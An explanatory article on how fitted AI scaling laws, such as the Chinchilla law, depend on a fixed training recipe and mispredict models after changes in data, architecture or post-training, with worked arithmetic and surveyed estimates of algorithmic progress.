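# How changes in training recipes break fitted AI scaling relationships

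## What a fitted scaling relationship holds fixed

A scaling relationship, more often called a scaling law, is a curve that researchers fit to AI models they have already trained to predict how well a larger one will do. The input is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The output is either the model's error at predicting text or its score on a test. Developers use these curves to plan training runs that they can afford only once, and forecasters use them to estimate when models will gain a capability. Some legislation and safety policies also rely on them, by treating training compute as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be.

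A fitted scaling curve predicts new models well only if they are trained with roughly the same recipe as the models it was fitted to. The recipe is everything about how developers train a model apart from its scale: the data, the architecture, the objective, and the stages after pretraining. Recipes have changed a great deal since 2024. Developers have improved their data, trained small models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), and moved to architectures that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text (mixture of experts). They have also used reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards, to get models to reason at length before answering. A curve fitted before these changes can mispredict newer models even if it fits the older ones very well.

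### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, an optimizer changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

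The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, since e^−1.94 ≈ 0.14. Post-training is further training on chosen examples or rewards, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, which has exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

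The standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The reasoning comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in more detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

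Even this shortcut assumes a particular training recipe. It leaves out the computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. That part is small for short texts, but *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, warns that the estimate may fail for models that read 128,000 tokens or more. The shortcut also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, and it leaves out all computation after pretraining.

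### The Chinchilla law, worked once

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final pretraining losses:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because nobody can fully predict text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. The law takes its name from Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the arithmetic runs as follows:

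- compute: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- penalty for model size: 406.4 / (70 × 10^9)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- penalty for data: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 0.083 + 0.163 + 1.69 ≈ 1.94

Most of that loss is E, which more compute cannot reduce. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers the predicted loss only to about 1.86. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute, and small errors in the constants matter more than they seem to.

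*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the same formula. The new fit gave A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172, which puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97. This differs from the published law's prediction by 0.03 or 0.04, about as much as that law predicts loss would fall if compute tripled. Two errors in the original work explain the difference. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution.

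The revision also changes the optimal split of compute between model size and training data. For a fixed compute budget, the best split makes α times the size penalty equal to β times the data penalty, because at that point the benefit of a slightly larger model is exactly offset by the harm of training on less text. With the published constants, the two products for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, so the optimum has far more text per parameter, about 70 tokens. With the revised constants, both products are about 0.028 and the optimum is around 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio the team used.

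The formula itself can also cause errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes the original Chinchilla runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the error to the way the formula simply adds the two penalties. In their data, scaling model size and text together lowers the loss more than the separate terms allow. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power, which adds one constant. This cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own set of runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's. An error of a few percent is therefore ordinary far beyond the fitted range, even when the training recipe hasn't changed.

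### Three kinds of curve

People use the word "scaling" for at least three different curves, and each makes its own silent assumption about the recipe.

The Chinchilla law relates compute to loss within one recipe. It assumes that the text, the way it is cut into tokens, the architecture and the optimizer settings stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues state that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the model sees less than one full pass over its data and that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Their models got visibly worse when the schedule's length was off by more than 25%.

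It is hard to tell how much the constants depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit of the same formula to C4, a public collection of web pages, with both exponents at 0.353 and E at about 1.87. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, this fit gives an optimal size of 70 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion from the original fit. The corrected ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also gives about 70 billion at that budget, so most of the gap probably comes from the fitting mistake rather than the data. The best way to split compute seems to carry over fairly well from one collection of text to another, but the loss values do not, because each law is fitted to loss on its own text.

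A second curve relates compute to a benchmark score. Some researchers fit it directly, while others fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. The loss-to-score step has its own condition, which *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) isolated by retraining models with one ingredient changed at a time. Across more than 6,000 saved models, changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the curve from pretraining loss to test loss. Changing the tokenizer or even the architecture shifted it little, and changing model size or optimizer settings hardly shifted it at all. So two models with equal loss should do about equally well on a test if they learned from the same data, but may not if they learned from different data. The experiments measured loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, and covered only pretraining. A compute-to-benchmark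 curve therefore assumes everything that a compute-to-loss curve does, and also that the data stay equally relevant to the test and that post-training does not change.

The third curve plots the best available capability against calendar time. One example is the trend in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A time trend combines growth in compute with improvements in recipes, so it does not hold the recipe fixed. Extrapolating it assumes that the two together will continue at their past pace. A better data filter need not break the trend, because the past rate already includes many such improvements, but a change in the pace does. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, starting at roughly the time when developers turned to reasoning models and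 reinforcement learning.

### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to what actually came next. A multiple-choice score also depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability over the wrong answers on offer, and that distribution fluctuates as models grow. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four possible answers, where the model assigns the right one a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the model picks the right one and scores a point. If all of it is on one wrong answer, the model picks that one and scores nothing.

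The team measured how closely scores on individual questions tracked compute in five families of models. On a science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the score compared the right answer with the wrong choices, only 40% of the questions met that threshold, and marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further. Averaging over many questions does not make the scores predictable again, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another can change the mark on one question without an opposite change on another.

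Results for whole benchmarks are correspondingly mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable link between loss and score in only 18 of them (39%). In the others, scores fell with scale, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. On one question-answering task, even changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets seemed better. Part of the difficulty may come from using a simple formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a small network that learned to extrapolate from other models' training histories had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves.

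Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With tokens per parameter fixed at 20, they found that accuracy Q follows −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute, with separate constants for each benchmark and an adjustment for guessing. They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss often fitted the smaller runs better, but its error on the larger runs was more than 4 points because errors in the first step grew in the second.

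This does not really contradict the 39%. The Apple team used one recipe throughout, chose its own twelve benchmarks, and left out runs that scored within five points of chance. It also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7. The team limits the law to a fixed data mixture and recipe, and one of its experiments shows why. It trained its main models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When it trained a second set on C4 alone, the same formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks, with new constants, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. The team did not test mixture-of-experts models, and it notes that post-training may require a different formula.

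### What a fit leaves unsaid

Readers of a scaling study often cannot tell what it held fixed. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, 45 give a quantified law, but only 28 describe how the curve was fitted and 19 provide the analysis code. Only 13 involved training a model above 2 billion parameters, and researchers have not agreed on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated. When Li and colleagues refitted laws to their own models, leaving out models above about 100 million parameters and using one learning rate for all sizes each changed the recommended ratio of text to model size considerably. Replacing the exact count of operations with 6ND made no visible difference.

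Tuning is another hidden condition. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a team that tunes too little will fit a curve with the wrong shape and may later mistake its own poor tuning for a change in how models scale.

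### Regime change

A regime change is a change in the training recipe large enough that a curve fitted before it mispredicts models trained after it by much more than the curve's ordinary error. That ordinary error can be several percent of the loss in a long extrapolation.

Whether something counts as a regime change also depends on which curve is fitted. Suppose a forecaster had seen only the Apple team's C4 models. For general knowledge questions, the old formula would also have fit the models trained on the mixture, with somewhat different constants. For programming problems, the forecaster would have drawn a flat line at chance, and the models trained on the mixture would have scored above it at the same training budgets. Conversely, a new architecture may lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute while leaving the relationship between loss and test results almost unchanged.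 Researchers often measure such shifts by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute under the old recipe would have to grow to match the new recipe's result.

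## How a new training recipe moves the curve

The compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe can vary with scale, so it is best to treat it as a function of compute, g(C). The new recipe with compute C does as well as the old recipe with compute g(C) × C, which is the run's effective compute. If the gain is 3 at 10^24 FLOP, a run of that size has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP relative to the old recipe. Some AI companies use effective compute in their safety policies.

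In an early use of the idea, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Such measurements depend heavily on details. Smoothing the learning rate schedule alone often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

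### Four kinds of break

A new recipe can shift the curve by a constant factor, change its slope, change the level at which it flattens out, or add an input that the compute axis does not include. One change can do several of these at once.

If a better optimizer halves the compute needed at every scale, then the gain g(C) is a constant factor of 2. On a logarithmic compute axis, the whole curve moves left and keeps its shape. A test on small models is enough to measure the gain, and forecasters can keep using the old curve if they account for it.

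**A change of slope.** Let R be the part of the loss that more compute can remove. Suppose that two recipes give the same R at 10^20 FLOP and that the new one has an exponent 10% larger:

- old recipe: R = R₀ × (C/10^20)^−a
- new recipe: R = R₀ × (C/10^20)^−1.1a

The old recipe needs g × C compute to reach the same R that the new recipe reaches with C, where g(C) = (C/10^20)^0.1. This gain is 1.26× at 10^21 FLOP and 3.2× at 10^25. A developer testing at 10^21 would barely notice it, because with a = 0.15, close to the value that the Chinchilla law implies, the new recipe's R is about 3% lower. At 10^19 FLOP the new recipe does worse than the old one, so a developer who tested only there would discard it.

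A new recipe can also change the ceiling on capability, which corresponds to a floor under the loss. Suppose the old recipe's loss flattens out at 2.0 and the new one's at 1.9, on curves of the same shape. With the Chinchilla law's exponent, the old recipe needs about 6× as much compute as the new one to reach a loss of 2.3, and 90× as much to reach 2.1. No amount of compute gets it to 2.0, so the gain there is undefined. No recipe can lower the floor set by the unpredictability of text, but a recipe can have a higher floor of its own, for instance when developers run out of new text and the data penalty stops falling.

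The 6ND estimate leaves out the compute that went into a teacher model whose outputs the new model learned from, and the compute a reasoning model uses for each answer. When either grows, the curve seems to move left even if total compute has not fallen. A developer who already has the teacher does gain, but the curve understates the compute needed to start from nothing.

### Ablations and scaling experiments

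In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which kinds of break account for past progress in pretraining. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. For each variant, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

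Most gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from moving a normalization step from after each layer to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Replacing a plain optimizer with AdamW, which adapts its step size to each parameter, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding token positions gave 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05×.

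Multiplying these gains together overstated their combined effect. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the gains from each step between the two predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55× and the measurement 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components come to depend on one another, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Removing one modern component would then exaggerate what it originally added. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since individual training runs, used in place of fitted curves, give 5.9× and 2.7×. But multiplying published gains together will probably give too high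 a total.

The team then trained three families of models at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One was the modern Transformer, one a "retro" Transformer without the four later changes, and one the LSTM. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

| Family | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
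| LSTM | 0.067 |

The later changes hardly affected the slope, so they shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, however, made the exponent 39% larger, almost four times the difference in the worked example. At that rate, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

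### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to small experiments, an incomplete count of parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

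Gundlach and colleagues took the published Chinchilla law as true and calculated how much compute the correction to Kaplan's rule saves at the same loss. By their formula, the best division of compute between parameters and tokens reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 7.3 at 10^23. The two recommendations are almost equally good near 10^19 FLOP, so experiments at that scale would have done little to expose the mistake. At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule calls for about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, whereas the published Chinchilla law calls for about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

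Fitting errors in the published law affect these gains. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives a gain of about 4× at 10^23 FLOP instead of 7.3×. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023, and multiplied three factors:

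- 352× for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× for the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's
- 2.6× for everything else, including 2× for mixture of experts, which they took from other studies

The total is about 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, the team calculates each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. At 10^16 FLOP the total is only about 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain expected from ten years of Moore's law. By this estimate, most of the measured progress came from applying a few changes at ever larger scales.

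This makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same recipe, using more compute each time. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, uses these results to argue that much of the progress in earlier estimates is an artefact. In its example, developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only scale up, yet the usual method still shows their algorithms improving every year.

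The evidence for a change of slope is stronger than that for any particular total. The experiments stop near 10^18 FLOP, and earlier for LSTMs, so the total depends on extending the curves by four to five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, would put the total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier total of 6,930×, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one of 21,400×.

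Tuning is a further worry, because Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size and took most other settings from earlier work. Lourie and colleagues, working with models of about the same size, needed 256 combinations of settings for an accurate law. Poor tuning probably matters more for the LSTM than for the Transformer, because little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, while the Transformer's exponent agrees with another group's. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. Their result does have some outside support. A 2021 study of acoustic models, which they cite, also found a steeper curve for Transformers, and their estimate of a 77× advantage at 2017 levels of compute is not far from an earlier estimate of 60×.

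The reconstruction also leaves out two important sources of progress, better training data and post-training. The team ran no experiments on data and excluded from the total an uncertain estimate of up to 3× for better data. It did not study post-training. The results therefore concern architecture and the division of compute up to 2023, and provide little evidence about the changes that have mattered most since 2024. Forethought also points to studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, so the reconstruction may underestimate the scale-dependent share of progress even within pretraining.

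### How fast does software improve each year?

Forecasters usually want a single number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. "Software progress" is a better name for this than "algorithmic progress", because it includes gains from better data. Most estimates come from records of published models, which differ in many ways at once.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, allowing each parameter and training token to become more effective over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The main version of their scaling law assumes that progress shifts the curve without changing its exponents. Versions with changing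 exponents fitted almost as well, so the historical data could not clearly distinguish a shift from a change in slope.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a more basic problem with the 2024 model, which assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality some have better ones, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with better algorithms use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and so understates progress. If they use less because they are already ahead, the fit overstates it. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and unmeasured algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and one of −0.5 produced 93%.

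Whitfill suspects that the estimated rate of progress is too high and could be off by a factor of about nine. The estimate is calculated by dividing by the exponent on data, which was about 0.04 in the historical fit but about 0.37 in experiments with a fixed recipe. The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not the yearly multiplier, so 3× a year would become about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons.

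Later work supports the premise that developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Separately, the team estimated that progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year.

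Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of Whitfill's problem. They estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and then measured how far newer models had moved from that line. The estimates differed widely between families, at 4×, 5× and 20× a year. The method also assumes that the slope stays constant over time, which the team did not have enough data to test.

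The highest estimates are for catching up, or reaching a score that an earlier model has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of several scores between 2023 and 2025. Distillation can make catching up faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can train their models on the outputs of the first model to reach a score.

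Small controlled experiments give much lower rates. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models on representative recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The combined gain from data and models over the six years was about 15×, a third of the product of their separate gains. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used a public contest in which entrants train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest holds the data and the approximate model size fixed, and some of the winning tricks may work only at that size.

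| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach | Contest with a small model and fixed data | 1.6× | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction relative to LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 6× |
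| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, 2023–2024 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the coming year |

Much of the disagreement arises because the rates measure different quantities. The lowest two rates describe small-scale pretraining, where scale-dependent changes have little effect. The highest includes post-training and often excludes the teacher model's compute.

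Anson Ho, first author on two of these papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho called Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate, but still thought software probably improves several-fold a year, because quite different methods support that rate. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, was about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure the gains from post-training properly.

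Ho also found it hard to explain a rate as fast as 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain, yet their architectures are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent changes both contribute, but isn't convinced that together they explain such a large gain. Scale dependence is a poor explanation for progress in the year before the review, because capabilities improved while training compute grew little.

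Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters when forecasters multiply separate growth rates together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into growth in effective compute of about 10× a year. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, forecasters can't assume the same algorithmic factor once compute stops growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link algorithms to compute differently, treating algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they estimate that AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, with 80% reliability, seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

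## Better training data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes many duplicates, menus, advertisements and garbled documents. Developers put a lot of work into choosing and cleaning this text. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't show which kind of break this work causes. If better data only made every token more useful, forecasters could correct an old curve with a single factor. Experiments that change only the data suggest that a single factor often isn't enough.

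### What each method could change

Developers have four main ways to improve training text. Filtering discards documents that break a rule or that a classifier scores as poor. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. In rewriting, a language model restates existing documents in cleaner prose or in another format, such as questions and answers. If that model is stronger than the one being trained, rewriting becomes partly a form of distillation. Targeted selection keeps the documents that most resemble the tasks a developer cares about.

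To compare datasets fairly, researchers need to use the same test text for all of them, because easy text gives a low loss regardless of what that text teaches the model. Using a shared test text changes the meaning of E, the floor in the loss law. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the floor in such comparisons as the unpredictability of the test text plus a penalty for how much the training text differs from it. Changing the training data can raise or lower that penalty.

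One would therefore expect the following effects on the three terms:

| Method | Data penalty, B/D^β | Size penalty, A/N^α | Floor, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Falls if the discarded text taught little; rises if new text runs out | Falls if small models wasted capacity on junk | Rises for test text like the text removed |
| Deduplication | Falls, because D no longer counts copies | Falls if models had memorised copies | Changes if the copies had distorted the mix of topics |
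| Rewriting | Falls if the new wording is easier to learn from | Falls if the new wording is simpler to represent | Rises if rare facts and phrasings disappear |
| Targeted selection | Falls for the target tasks | Falls, because the model has less to cover | Falls for the target, rises elsewhere |

Theory is of little help in predicting the exponents. One theory is that they depend on how many dimensions the text varies along, with loss falling faster when there are fewer. If so, removing garbled text should steepen the curve, while deduplication might flatten it. Another theory is that the exponents depend on how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. When Ardalani and colleagues checked this across their filtered datasets, the word-frequency exponent had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

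### Filters that change every constant

Ardalani and colleagues built 23 datasets from about 3 trillion tokens of English web text. They made 14 with filters that removed offensive pages, badly formatted pages or duplicates, or that sorted pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. For the other nine, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote documents as encyclopedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Some of these nine mixed rewritten text with ordinary web text.

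The team trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, more than 100 for each dataset. It measured their loss on held-out web text and on collections such as books, patents and Wikipedia, and then fitted the Chinchilla formula to each dataset separately. Five of the filtered datasets gave these constants:

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
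| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| As above, high PageRank only | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| As above but all PageRanks, exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Better training data changes every constant, often with opposing effects. Removing offensive pages raised α, which makes extra parameters more valuable, but it also raised A, which increases the starting size penalty. Further filtering cut B to about a tenth of its starting value and lowered β from 0.23 to 0.16, so the data penalty starts smaller but shrinks less with each additional token. Rewriting the text entirely as questions and answers raised A from about 3,400 to 14,400 and α from 0.38 to 0.47, but hardly changed E.

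The constants are better evidence of the direction of these changes than of the level of loss. The constants in the table predict a loss above 8 for a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens of the starting text. The published Chinchilla law predicts about 2.3 for the same model on the kind of text it was fitted to, and harder test text is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some of the change in the fitted values could also come from the fitting itself. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Ardalani and colleagues treat this as a real tension between coefficients and exponents, but fitting errors would produce the same pattern, because the effects of a larger coefficient and a steeper exponent can nearly cancel over a limited range of sizes.

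The team checked this by pairing each training set with 13 test sets. In 59% of the 299 pairs, the ordinary formula gave E below 0.1, which would mean that a good enough model could predict the text almost perfectly. The problem was worst when the training and test text differed a lot or when there were few large runs. A revised fit that pulls E towards a plausible value reduced the share to 3.3%, and the differences between the filters remained. The exponents therefore probably do change, although any single constant could be very inaccurate.

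### Crossing curves and the 182-fold spread

Ardalani and colleagues often saw the scaling curves for different datasets cross, so the dataset that does best in a small experiment can be the wrong one for a large run. The best choice also depends on whether the developer is short of parameters, tokens or compute. Mixtures of rewritten and natural text did better than either alone, but the best proportion changed with compute.

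Changes in the constants also affect how a developer should divide compute between model size and training tokens. At the compute used for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the optimal model size differed by up to 14× between datasets, and the optimal number of tokens by up to 13×. Because a fixed compute budget determines the product of model size and tokens, a smaller optimal model means more tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore differed by up to 14 × 13, or 182×.

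The 182-fold spread is an extrapolation. Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times more than the largest runs behind the fits, which used 2 to 4 × 10^21. The fitted exponents imply that the spread about doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so it would have been roughly 5× to 10× for those largest runs. That is still large, and it means that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the training text, even though the Chinchilla and C4 fits happened to agree on it.

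The team's reported compute savings from deduplication also depend on projected losses. By the team's estimates, removing exact duplicates made training 100 times as efficient while leaving 83% of the text, and removing near-duplicates as well cut the compute needed by another factor of 10. Yet the team reports a total saving of 300×, not 1,000×, over no deduplication. The factors probably don't multiply because each depends on the loss at which the team compared the curves. The curve for exact deduplication also has a floor of 0.05, the kind of implausible value that the team warns about. Deduplication very likely saves more compute than the reduction in text alone would suggest, but the 100× figure is weak evidence of how much.

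Some crossings, including any near 10^24 FLOP, also lie beyond the range of compute used in the training runs. The evidence that coefficients and exponents changed is stronger because it comes from the runs themselves.

### Quality as a multiplier on tokens

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose a much simpler law. They describe the quality of a dataset by one number, Q, which is 1 for clean data and lower for worse data:

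L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Quality appears only in the data term, so poor data has the same effect as having less data. To find out how much less, put Q inside the power of β:

B/(D^β Q^γ) = B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β

The effective number of tokens is therefore D × Q^(γ/β). For the two tasks that the team tested, the fitted values give:

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Effective share at Q = 0.75 | Effective share at Q = 0.5 |
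|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 75% | 50% |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 82% | 62% |

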